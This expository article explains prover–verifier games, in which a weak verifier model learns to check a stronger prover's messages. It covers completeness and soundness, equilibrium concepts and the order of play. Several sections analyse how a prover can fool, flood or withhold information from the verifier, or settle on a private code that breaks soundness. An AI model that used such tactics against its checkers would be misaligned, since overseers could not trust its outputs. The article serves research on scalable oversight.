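# Prover–Verifier Games: Order of Play, Rewards and Equilibria

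## What a prover–verifier game is and what it should produce

A prover–verifier game trains two machine-learning models against each other so that the weaker one can check what the stronger one tells it. The stronger model, the prover, sends a message or a worked solution meant to convince the verifier. The verifier, the weaker model, reads the problem and the message and accepts or rejects. The designers trust only the verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game, and later designs changed its rewards and messages. In every version, the designers hope that play settles on answers the verifier can reliably check. Whether it does depends on which player commits first, what each knows at that moment, and how the training rewards each.

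People and small models often have to judge work that they could not have produced. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a powerful system that can solve every task in a hard programming domain, but in a way too inscrutable to trust. A weaker model that cannot write the code may still be able, with the right help, to tell whether it meets its specification. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" to mean that a reader can follow an explanation closely enough to spot any error, and compares this demand to the requirement that courts publish written opinions. Correctness alone does not make a solution legible. In the paper's experiments, people working under time pressure found it hard to evaluate solutions from a language model trained only for correct final answers to grade-school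 mathematics problems.

### Proofs for a weak checker

The prover and verifier come from computational complexity theory, which treats a proof as an exchange between two machines. The prover has unlimited computing time, but the verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

The simplest transaction of this kind defines the class of problems known as NP. The prover writes down one string, a certificate, and the verifier checks it against the problem. Cook (2022) defines the class through a "checking relation" that a machine can test in polynomial time. An input w has the answer "yes" exactly when some certificate y of at most polynomial length stands in the relation to w. For example, one problem in NP asks whether any assignment of values makes a formula in 100 true-or-false variables true. There are 2^100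 assignments, about 10^30, and every known method needs a very long search for some formulas. But given an assignment that works, a checker only has to substitute the values and evaluate the formula once. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives an everyday example. A guest at a party who wonders whether she knows anyone there has to tour the whole room, but if the host points out Rose by the dessert tray, she can check with one glance.

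In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) thought NP was too narrow a definition of proof because it covers only proofs that can be "written down in a book". They also wanted to include proofs "explained in class", where the listener asks questions. Their interactive proofs let the verifier toss coins, exchange several messages with the prover and accept a small chance of error.

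A toy version of their example shows why this is useful. When a square is divided by 7, any nonzero remainder is 1, 2 or 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not such a remainder. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks a random square not divisible by 7. On heads it sends the square's remainder, and on tails it multiplies the square by 3 first. It then asks the prover which way the coin fell. Tails always produces 3, 5 or 6, so a prover that can recognise the remainders of squares answers correctly every time. If the prover had falsely made the same claim about 2, heads and tails would both produce 1, 2 or 4, and the prover could only guess. It would guess correctly in twenty rounds out of twenty about once in a million attempts. The verifier could check the claim alone when the divisor is 7, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so for a very large divisor whose factors are unknown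 to the verifier. The verifier relies on its secret coin toss rather than the prover's honesty.

The 2021 game is closest to NP because the prover sends one message and the verifier doesn't reply. It also differs from the classical theory in that both players are neural networks, so the verifier has to learn the checking rule instead of being given one by a mathematician, and the prover has to learn what to send.

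### Completeness and soundness

A proof procedure should make it possible to prove true statements and impossible to prove false ones. Complexity theorists call these properties completeness and soundness. Anil and colleagues define them for yes-or-no questions as follows.

- The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "yes".
- The verifier is *sound* if no prover can trick it into answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

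Completeness requires only one good prover, while soundness must hold against every prover. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. The verifier rejects whenever the proof fails, so the prover must be able to establish a "yes" but never has to establish a "no", an asymmetry that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*.

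Anil and colleagues restate completeness and soundness as recall and precision for a learned classifier. Recall is the share of true yes-instances that the verifier accepts. Precision is the share of the instances it accepts that are true yes-instances. A good protocol makes perfect recall possible with some prover and guarantees perfect precision against every prover.

Suppose there are 50 yes-instances and 50 no-instances. With a helpful prover, the verifier accepts all the yes-instances and nothing else, so recall and precision are both 1. With a lazy prover whose messages are mostly useless, the verifier accepts only 20 instances, all of them yes-instances, and recall drops to 0.4. Completeness still holds, since a better prover exists. With a cunning prover, the verifier accepts all 50 yes-instances but also 10 no-instances. Precision drops to 50/60, about 0.83, and soundness fails regardless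 of how well the verifier did with the first two provers.

Real systems make mistakes, so the definition has to allow for errors. Hammond and Adam-Day define the completeness error as the largest chance of wrongly rejecting a yes-instance with the intended prover, and the soundness error as the largest chance of wrongly accepting a no-instance with any prover. They call a protocol *valid* if the two add up to less than 1. The threshold is 1 because a verifier that ignores everything and accepts at random always has errors that add up to 1. If it accepts with probability 0.3, for example, its completeness error is 0.7 and its soundness error is 0.3. A valid protocol therefore does better in the worst case than any such verifier.

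Kirchner and colleagues define completeness and soundness for solutions rather than questions. Their verifier reads a worked answer to a mathematics problem and estimates whether it is correct. Completeness requires the helpful prover to produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts, so it depends on the prover's ability as well as the verifier's judgement. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family. It doesn't cover incorrect solutions from a larger or differently built model, which might get past the same verifier.

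### The game of 2021

FindThePlus, a task from Anil and colleagues, illustrates the setup of a prover–verifier game. Each image is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue cells containing exactly one plus sign, three cells wide and three high. In the paper's illustrations, the question is whether the plus is blue. The prover sees the entire image. The verifier can process only part of it, so it depends on the prover's advice about where to look, though it can ignore that advice. The plus can fit in 64 places on the grid, so a verifier that inspected one three-by-three patch at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of picking the one containing the whole plus.

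In a complete and sound protocol for this task, the prover names a location, and the verifier looks there and answers "yes" only if it sees a blue plus. The prover can point to a blue plus if there is one, and otherwise no location will convince the verifier. The designers do not write this protocol into the networks, which have to learn it from the incentives. The prover's message is a list of 32 numbers with no meaning assigned beforehand, and the verifier's network converts it into a choice of regions to inspect.

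Play on a single instance goes like this. An image x arrives, with a correct label y that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover sends a message z. The verifier then assigns a probability to each label, and the exchange is over. Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss, averaged over instances and messages:

- verifier's loss = −log p(y | x, z)
- prover's loss = −log p(1 | x, z)

Here p(y | x, z) is the probability the verifier gives to label y after receiving the image x and the message z. Both formulas are log losses, so each is zero when the desired answer gets probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The desired answer is the true label for the verifier and always "yes" for the prover.

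Write q for the probability of "yes". On a yes-instance y equals 1, so both losses are −log q. They are the same function, and anything that helps one player helps the other. On a no-instance the prover's loss is still −log q, but the verifier's becomes −log(1 − q). The first falls as q rises and the second climbs. With natural logarithms the values are:

| Correct answer | Probability of "yes" (q) | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
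|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Yes | 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| No | 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

So the prover needs no separate instruction to help or to deceive. A single reward for "yes" makes it a collaborator when there is a blue plus and an attacker when there is not. In the first case its best message leads the verifier to the plus, and in the second its best hope is to point at whichever patch most resembles one. (Later designs split these jobs between "helpful" and "sneaky" roles.)

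An attacker is useful because a prover and verifier that share an aim on every image can do well without any checking. They might settle on a private code in which the prover points to the left edge for "yes" and the right edge for "no". The verifier could then score perfectly by reading the code without examining the cells, but it would be wrong on every no-instance if it met a prover that always pointed left. Anil and colleagues similarly warn that high accuracy can come from the verifier picking up the prover's "tell", some feature of its messages that happens to go with the label. A prover that always argues for "yes" has an incentive to break such a code, because it gains from sending the "yes" signal on no-instances.

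The logarithm in the loss also matters. The slope of the loss with respect to the verifier's raw score for the desired answer is −(1 − p), where p is that answer's probability. Its size is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.1 at p = 0.9, so the pressure on a player to change fades only as the answer it wants becomes more likely. But the loss is infinite at p = 0, so if the verifier rejects even one no-instance with complete certainty whatever the prover sends, the prover's average loss is infinite. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues smoothed the verifier's training targets, which discourages probabilities of exactly zero.

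### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Predicting the outcome of a game requires an equilibrium concept as well as the players' incentives, and the literature on prover–verifier games uses two such concepts. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The other, the follower, observes it and chooses a best response, the strategy that gives it the highest payoff given the leader's. The leader anticipates this response when choosing its strategy.

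A tram company and a passenger illustrate both. A ticket costs 3 euros. The fine for riding without one is 60 euros, and it goes to the city. Each inspection costs the company 1 euro. If both choose at the same time, the company saves money by never inspecting, whatever the passenger does, so the passenger rides free. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the company earns nothing. If the company instead makes a public, binding commitment to inspect 6 trips in every 100, riding free costs the passenger 3.60 euros on average. The passenger therefore buys a ticket, and the company earns an average of 2.94 euros a trip after paying for inspections. The company could lower the rate to just above 5 in 100 and still sell the ticket, which is the strategy a Stackelberg leader looks for. If the passenger commits first, the company has no reason to inspect whatever it observes, so the passenger rides free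 again.

Anil and colleagues define both concepts using loss functions. Let L₁(w₁, w₂) be the first player's loss when the players use strategies w₁ and w₂. In a Nash equilibrium, w₁ minimises L₁ with w₂ held fixed, and w₂ minimises the second player's loss with w₁ held fixed. If the first player leads, w₁ instead minimises L₁(w₁, w₂\*(w₁)), where w₂\*(w₁) is the follower's best response to w₁. The leader therefore accounts for how the follower will react.

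The game needs a rule for ties, because at exactly 5 inspections in 100 the passenger is indifferent and the company's income depends on what he chooses. Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity that equilibria are unique, whereas Hammond and Adam-Day have the leader plan for whichever of the follower's tied replies is worst for the leader. Both papers and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) share the same core definition, in which the leader makes a binding choice and the follower responds to it.

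### Committing first and speaking first

Anil and colleagues favour versions of the game in which the verifier "plays first", meaning that it chooses its strategy before the prover does. A strategy here is a full set of network weights. The prover's weights fix what message it would send for every possible image, and the verifier's weights fix how it would answer every possible pairing of image and message. The order in which the players choose strategies is separate from the order in which they speak. In the 2021 game and its one-message descendants, the prover always speaks first. After the image arrives, the prover sends its message and then the verifier answers.

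In a verifier-leading game, the verifier settles its rule before the prover settles its own. In FindThePlus, the verifier's rule might be "go to the place named and say yes only if a blue plus is there", and the prover adapts its weights to that rule before play. In a prover-leading game, the prover first fixes what it will say about every image, and the verifier then works out the best way to interpret it. During play, the prover speaks first and the verifier replies in both games.

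Kirchner and colleagues use the verifier-leading order, and so does *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* studies a different game and lets the prover lead, because its method of constructing the opponent's strategy works only once the prover's strategy is fixed. The verifier-leading order matches the way a checker that people intend to rely on would be used. After training, the verifier's weights are fixed, and anyone with a stronger model can search for messages that exploit them. Soundness requires that this search fail. It also matters whether a player chooses its weights before or after it sees the instance, such as an image. Anil and colleagues get eight different games by varying this timing together with the order of play.

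## Who commits first, and when the problem is revealed

Who commits first and when the instance is revealed together define eight games, and every equilibrium is good in only two of them. An instance includes both the input and the correct label, so a player that sees it before choosing a strategy also sees the answer. Anil and colleagues compare each game's equilibria with the complete and sound protocols. Equilibrium is *necessary* if every complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and *sufficient* if every equilibrium is a complete and sound pair. If equilibrium is not necessary, the players may move away from a good protocol they have already found, and if it is not sufficient, they may settle on a bad one.

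| Order of events | Necessary | Sufficient | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover and verifier together, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
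| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

In this game, a prover that must commit first does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the label. This resembles "flood-the-zone", a disinformation tactic that pollutes the supply of information until people cannot tell what is true. Committing first is not always a disadvantage for provers. In the debate game of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a prover that commits first and always answers correctly wins against any opponent, regardless of the opponent's computing power.

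### A game with three messages

A very small game shows most of what happens in the table. Anil and colleagues adapt it from the binary erasure channel, a model of a line that either transmits a bit correctly or loses it, but never flips it. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct label is the same as the input, so 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". The prover sees the input, sends one of the messages 0, 1 or 2, and always argues for "yes". It can choose between two policies:

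- p₁ sends 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 1.
- p₂ sends 2 on both inputs.

The verifier sees only the message. It has three basic policies:

- v₁ accepts message 1 and rejects the others.
- v₂ rejects everything.
- v₃ accepts everything.

The verifier may also mix these policies by giving each a weight. For example, an equal mix of v₂ and v₃ assigns probability 0.5 to "yes" after any message.

Message 1 works as a proof that nobody can forge, because neither prover policy sends it on input 0. Message 2 is the lost bit and carries no information. The pair p₁ and v₁ is therefore a complete and sound protocol. With natural logarithms, the average losses over the two inputs are:

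| Prover | Verifier | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | v₁ | 0 | infinite |
| p₁ | v₂ | infinite | infinite |
| p₁ | v₃ | infinite | 0 |
| p₁ | half v₂, half v₃ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| p₂ | v₁ | infinite | infinite |
| p₂ | v₂ | infinite | infinite |
| p₂ | v₃ | infinite | 0 |
| p₂ | half v₂, half v₃ | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Log loss has no upper limit, so a player's average loss is infinite if the answer that player wants gets zero probability on even one input. The prover's average loss is therefore infinite whenever the verifier rejects either input with certainty, even if the rejection is correct.

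### A verifier that already knows the answer

If the players see the instance before the verifier chooses its strategy, the verifier can choose v₃ when the input is 1 and v₂ when it is 0. Its loss is then zero, whatever the prover sends. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier, a constant policy that returns the right answer to the given problem. Their definition of the game includes every constant policy in the verifier's strategy set, so the verifier always has this option.

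The result holds even though the verifier is supposed to be too weak to solve the problem. No verifier of limited size could work out whether an arbitrary formula in 100 variables has a satisfying assignment, but "always answer yes" is about the simplest policy a network can have, and it takes no computation. The difficulty is knowing which constant to choose, and a game that reveals the label first removes that difficulty. An equilibrium depends only on the losses of the available strategies, not on whether a player could have found its strategy by its own reasoning.

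In training, an optimiser with access to the labels chooses the verifier's weights. If it could refit the weights to each instance, it could reach zero loss by shifting the network's output to match the label. The network would not need the messages, so training would not teach it to use them. The verifier would then start the next problem with the constant output fitted to the last one. In the three-message game, a verifier that had settled on v₃ after an input of 1 would wrongly accept every input of 0.

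The remedy is to make the verifier choose one strategy for all instances before seeing any of them. Then v₂ and v₃ each have an infinite average loss, and an even mixture of them has a loss of 0.693. The verifier can reach zero loss only by using the messages.

The argument from constant policies clearly shows that equilibrium is not sufficient in these four games, but it gives weaker support to the claim that equilibrium is not necessary. If the instance comes first in the three-message game, neither player can gain by deviating from p₁ and v₁, so this pair ties with the trivial verifier. Anil and colleagues assume unique equilibria, which excludes such ties. Either way, these games do not favour the useful protocol over the useless one.

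### When neither player moves first

In the simultaneous game, both players choose a strategy before the instance appears, and neither sees the other's choice. The relevant concept is Nash equilibrium, and the three-message game has exactly two such equilibria.

One equilibrium is the good protocol, p₁ with v₁. The verifier's loss is zero there, and against v₁ the prover's loss is infinite under both of its policies, so neither player gains by changing policy alone.

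The other consists of p₂ and an even mixture of v₂ and v₃. The prover's messages carry no useful information, and the verifier ignores them. Each player's loss is 0.693. If the verifier alone switched to v₁, it would receive message 2 on input 1 and reject a yes-instance with certainty, so its loss would become infinite. If the prover alone switched to p₁, its loss would stay at 0.693 because the verifier would still ignore its messages. The verifier would gain if both players switched to the good protocol, but it cannot make that happen alone. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem.

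The bad equilibrium is fragile, however. When the prover uses p₂, message 1 never arrives, so the verifier's loss doesn't depend on how it would treat that message. The verifier could therefore switch to a mixture of half v₁ and half v₃ without changing its loss. It would still assign 0.5 to "yes" after message 2, but it would now accept message 1 with certainty. The prover would then gain by switching to p₁, which would cut its loss from 0.693 to 0.347. The equilibrium therefore holds only if the verifier would also ignore message 1, which it has never received. A prover that sends every message at least occasionally gives the verifier a reason to learn the difference between them, and Anil and colleagues assume such a prover at the start of their convergence proof for gradient descent.

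### The verifier-leading theorem

If the verifier commits first, the bad equilibrium disappears. The prover sees the commitment and adapts to it, so the two don't have to switch strategies at the same time. The verifier can therefore compare the outcomes of its possible commitments. Its loss is 0.693 if it commits to the even mixture of v₂ and v₃, and zero if it commits to v₁ and the prover replies with p₁.

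Anil and colleagues generalise this reasoning into a theorem about both games in which the verifier commits before the prover and before the instance appears. In these games, a pair of strategies is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it is a complete and sound protocol. The theorem assumes an abstract yes-or-no problem in which the input fully determines the label. The prover's policy assigns one message to each input, and the verifier may mix any of its basic policies.

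The proof relies on three premises. The paper states only the first in full.

- A perfect verifier exists in the class. At least one of the verifier's basic policies, v\*, must be complete and sound without any error. In FindThePlus, this means that the verifier's network can represent the rule of checking the named place for a blue plus.
- The prover can choose its message separately for each input. This holds in the paper's example from complexity theory, where the prover may use any mapping from inputs to messages and the verifier is a Boolean circuit of limited size.
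- Every input has positive probability. Otherwise the verifier could make mistakes on some inputs without any effect on its average loss.

The first premise rules out tasks in which the same input is sometimes labelled "yes" and sometimes "no", as well as any verifier that cannot avoid errors. Hammond and Adam-Day restate the theorem with zero completeness and soundness error, and they show that equilibria may not correspond to valid protocols when verifiers make mistakes.

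A prover with only two policies shows why the second premise matters. One policy proves every yes-instance and sends harmless messages on the no-instances. The other fools the verifier on a single no-instance but sends nonsense everywhere else. A prover that maximizes acceptances would choose the honest policy. The verifier's loss would then be zero, so it would have no incentive to change, even though a policy that fools it exists. A prover that can choose message by message would combine the proofs with the one successful trick, and the flaw would increase the verifier's loss.

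The third premise is easy to satisfy in theory but weak in practice. Suppose a prover can persuade the verifier to assign "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a no-instance that comes up once in a million draws. The verifier's average loss rises by about 0.0000007. That is enough to rule out an exact equilibrium, but it would have almost no effect on training.

### Both directions of the proof

The proof that equilibrium is necessary starts from a perfect verifier v\* and a prover p\* that can always convince it of a true "yes". The verifier's loss is zero, and log loss is never negative, so no other commitment could lower it. The prover's loss is also zero on a yes-instance. On a no-instance, soundness means that no other message could lower the prover's loss. The pair is therefore an equilibrium.

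To prove sufficiency, Anil and colleagues show that a verifier cannot be in equilibrium if it puts any weight on a basic policy that is incomplete or unsound.

1. If the policy is incomplete, there is a yes-instance on which no message convinces it. The verifier cannot give that instance a probability of 1, so its loss is above zero.
2. If the policy is unsound, there is a no-instance on which some message fools it. The prover moves second and sends such a message, so the verifier's loss is again above zero.
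3. The verifier could have committed to v\* instead. The prover would have replied with correct proofs, and the verifier's loss would have been zero.
4. The flawed verifier therefore has a better commitment available and is not in equilibrium.

For example, suppose the verifier puts a weight of 0.2 on a policy that a message can fool on one no-instance, and that instance has a probability of 0.1. After the fooling message, the verifier gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.8, so its average loss is at least 0.1 × 0.223, or about 0.022. Even this small loss means that a leader would not choose this strategy in equilibrium, because it could choose v\* and have zero loss.

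*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proves a similar theorem for a game in which a translator model rewrites a solver's solutions for the verifier. A verifier that leads can reach zero classification loss, so it must reach it in equilibrium. If it still accepted some incorrect solution to any degree, a translator rewarded for passing off wrong answers would switch to that solution, which contradicts the equilibrium. The proof uses a perfect classifier of solutions to show that zero loss is possible. This assumes a stronger verifier than the 2021 theorem does, because a perfect classifier recognises every correct answer, however badly explained, while v\* only has to recognise a suitable proof. According to the 2026 proof, however, the equilibrium verifier need not be a perfect classifier.

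The two verifier-leading games differ in what the prover knows when it responds. If the instance comes last, the prover has to choose one policy for all instances, whereas a prover that sees the instance before moving can tailor its strategy to it. With a finite set of inputs and no limit on the prover's policies, the order makes little difference, because a policy can list the best message for each input in advance. A real network cannot store such a list for every possible image, so an attacker who works on one image at a time may find messages that the network would miss. Anil and colleagues relate the two games to two tests in which they freeze the trained verifier and attack it. Continuing to train the prover against the frozen verifier corresponds to the game in which the instance comes last, and optimising the message for each instance corresponds to the game in which the prover has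 already seen it.

### From Stackelberg to Nash

For the simultaneous game, Anil and colleagues prove only that every complete and sound pair (p\*, v\*) is a Nash equilibrium. When v\* is fixed, the prover can neither improve on its proofs nor fool the verifier, and when p\* is fixed, the verifier already has zero loss. The converse is false because the silent prover and the deaf verifier are also in equilibrium, but they are not a complete and sound pair.

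By the two theorems, every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol, and every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader can sometimes gain by changing its strategy once the follower has responded. The tram company that commits to inspecting 6 trips in 100 gets the passenger to buy tickets, but once he is buying them, it could save 0.06 euros a trip by dropping the inspections. Its strategy works only because the commitment is binding. A perfect verifier's loss is already zero, so it would have no reason to change its rule even if it were free to.

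Stackelberg equilibria take a lot of computation to find, because the leader has to account for how the follower's weights would change in response to each of its own adjustments. Anil and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium in their simulations and then check whether it is also a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The corollary guarantees that this search doesn't exclude the protocols they want, but the search may still find a bad Nash equilibrium instead.

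### Why the prover would bother to prove

The sufficiency proof contains two weak steps. The analysis of them here is independent and does not come from Anil and colleagues.

The claim that the prover will reply to v\* with correct proofs is a weak step. The paper considers the prover's incentives instance by instance, and on a yes-instance a proof is clearly better than silence. But when the instance is revealed last, the prover has to minimise its average loss over all instances. A perfectly sound verifier rejects every no-instance with certainty, which makes that average infinite whatever the prover does on the yes-instances. The prover therefore has no incentive to prove anything, because its average loss is the same either way.

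The tie disappears if the verifier is never completely certain. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 where it would have accepted and 0.01 where it would have rejected. In the three-message game, the prover's losses are then:

| Verifier | Prover | Loss on input 1 | Loss on input 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Proves (p₁) | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Certain | Does not prove (p₂) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
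| Smoothed | Proves (p₁) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 |
| Smoothed | Does not prove (p₂) | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Against the smoothed verifier, the prover's average loss is 2.31 if it proves and 4.61 if it does not, so it has a definite incentive to prove. Anil and colleagues also use smoothing in their analysis of training, but not in the theorem.

Showing the prover the instance before it moves also restores the incentive to prove. On a yes-instance, its loss is then zero if it proves and infinite if it doesn't. On a no-instance it remains indifferent, but this does no harm because the verifier rejects every message. The theorem is therefore better supported for the order "verifier, instance, prover" than for "verifier, prover, instance". A bounded loss function would also restore the incentive. If the prover's loss were the probability of rejection, its average loss against v₁ would be 0.5 with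 p₁ and 1 with p₂.

How much the tie matters depends on the definition of equilibrium. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, tied followers choose what is best for the leader, so the prover proves and the theorem holds. Under Hammond and Adam-Day's worst-case rule, v₁ is a terrible commitment, because the prover might reply with p₂ and leave the verifier with an infinite loss.

The verifier can protect itself by committing to 99 per cent v₁ and 1 per cent v₃. It then accepts message 1 with certainty and any other message with probability 0.01. The prover strictly prefers to prove, and the verifier's average loss is only 0.005. The verifier can bring this loss as close to zero as it likes by reducing the share of v₃, but with no v₃ the tie returns. The three-message game therefore has no exact verifier-leading equilibrium under the worst-case rule, and the theorem holds only approximately.

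### Perfect verifiers that do not mix

The other weak step in the proof is the claim that a verifier mixing over policies has zero loss if it puts no weight on any incomplete or unsound policy. This is false when two perfect policies read the same message differently.

Suppose that in FindThePlus one verifier policy reads a message as row first, and another reads it as column first. Each is perfect with a prover that uses its convention. Now suppose the verifier gives each policy a weight of one half, and an image has a blue plus in row 3, column 7. If the prover sends "3, 7", the row-first policy finds the plus, but the column-first policy looks in row 7, column 3, where there is none. If the prover sends "7, 3", only the column-first policy finds it. Either way the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and its loss on that image is 0.693. The policies agree only when the row and column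 are the same, which is true of 8 of the 64 positions. If all positions are equally likely, the average loss on images with a blue plus is 56/64 × 0.693, or about 0.61.

The mixture is still sound, because neither policy accepts a red plus. But it is incomplete, even though both policies are complete.

The theorem survives because the verifier can do better by dropping one of the two conventions. Either policy alone gives it zero loss if the prover follows, so the mixture is not an equilibrium. A small change repairs the proof, so that it no longer depends on which basic policies make up the verifier. If ties go the verifier's way, committing to v\* guarantees zero loss, so any equilibrium verifier must also have zero loss. Since every input has positive probability, the verifier must be exactly right on each input when the prover sends its most persuasive message. This gives completeness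 on yes-instances and soundness on no-instances, because if the most persuasive message has no chance of success on a no-instance, neither does any other.

A game can thus have several good equilibria with different conventions, and a prover trained for one may be of little use in another. For example, a prover that learned to send the row first would get the verifier that expects the column first to accept only one in eight blue pluses, but it could not get that verifier to accept a red one.

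## Why letting the prover commit first fails

A prover that commits first decides how much the verifier will learn, because the verifier then makes the best use of the messages it receives. In the three-message game, the prover compares two policies.

If the prover commits to p₁, its messages reveal the input. The verifier's best response is then v₁, its only strategy with zero loss. But v₁ gives "yes" a probability of zero on input 0, so the prover's log loss on that input is infinite, which makes its average loss infinite too.

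If the prover commits to p₂, every message is 2 and the verifier learns nothing. The verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5, so the prover's loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, on both inputs. The prover prefers this to an infinite loss, so it chooses p₂ and hides all information from the verifier.

Anil and colleagues use this calculation to prove that equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good protocol when the prover leads. It is not necessary because p₁ and v₁ form a complete and sound pair but are not an equilibrium, since the prover could do better by committing to a different strategy. To show that it is not sufficient, they use p₂ and the 50/50 verifier, which are an equilibrium even though this verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a no-instance. The verifier's other best responses to p₂ differ from this one only in how they treat message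 1, which p₂ never sends. They all give "yes" a probability of 0.5 after message 2, so the result doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

Partial honesty does not help the prover either. Suppose the prover randomises, sending message 1 on only some yes-instances and message 2 on everything else. The verifier then treats message 2 as evidence of a no-instance, and this evidence gets stronger the more often the prover sends message 1 on yes-instances.

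| Share of yes-instances proved | Probability of "yes" after message 2 | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.824 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 1.319 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

The prover's loss falls to zero on the instances it proves, but it rises by more on the others.

### The shape of the prover's loss

The prover would still hide its information if the loss in the example were finite. Suppose its messages raise the verifier's probability of "yes" to 0.9 half of the time and lower it to 0.1 the other half. Compared with silence, the prover's loss falls by 0.588 in the first case and rises by 1.609 in the second. Its average loss is 1.204, against 0.693 for saying nothing.

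If a verifier interprets messages correctly, its beliefs must average out to the original probability, so any message that raises its belief requires another that lowers it. The prover can only choose how widely to spread the beliefs around that average. The logarithm is concave, so a step up from the average gains less than an equal step down loses. Spreading the beliefs therefore always leaves a prover with log loss worse off on average.

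In economics, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a general version of this result for a sender who commits to a way of producing information for a receiver. The sender does best to disclose nothing if its payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and everything if its payoff is convex, or upward-bending. The table applies this to the three-message game, where the verifier still has log loss and so reports its belief q as the probability of "yes".

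| Prover's payoff | Average if it reveals (p₁) | Average if it hides (p₂) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| log q | minus infinity | −0.693 | Hide |
| −(1 − q)² | −0.5 | −0.25 | Hide |
| q | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| q² | 0.5 | 0.25 | Reveal |

The prover still hides when its payoff is −(1 − q)², which has no infinities. Anil and colleagues allow other convex functions in place of the log loss, but switching the prover to another strictly convex loss would not remove the problem, because its payoff would still be strictly concave.

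With the linear payoff q, the prover's average payoff is the average probability of "yes", which is 0.5 however informative the messages are. Both p₁ with v₁ and p₂ with the 50/50 verifier are therefore equilibria. Being an equilibrium becomes necessary for a good protocol in this game, but it is still not sufficient.

The payoff q² gives the prover a reason to reveal the answer, but not to prove it. A prover that moves first could commit to a private code, such as left for "yes" and right for "no". The verifier's best response would be to read the code, because the prover cannot depart from its commitment. Both players would do as well as with real proofs, but the protocol would not be sound. Soundness must hold against every strategy a prover might use, and a verifier that moves second only has to respond well to the one the prover has committed to.

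### When the verifier must say yes or no

A verifier with log loss reports the probability it believes, so if it gives "yes" a 0.6 chance of being correct, it reports 0.6. With a linear loss, it would report 1 instead, because its expected loss from reporting q is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1. In general, a verifier with linear loss reports 1 ("yes") if its belief is above 0.5 and 0 ("no") if it is below.

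A prover-leading game with such a verifier has the same mathematical form as Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. Anil and colleagues do not cite the persuasion literature, so the comparison here is a mathematical one. (An economist's post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, relates the model to worries about persuasive AI.)

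In the example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He designs an investigation by choosing which tests to run and which witnesses to question. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

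His best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. Out of 100 defendants, it returns "guilty" for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A "guilty" result is therefore correct half of the time, which leaves the judge indifferent. By assumption, she then does what the prosecutor prefers.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Wrong convictions | Wrong acquittals |
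|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. She makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases, as many as she would with no evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

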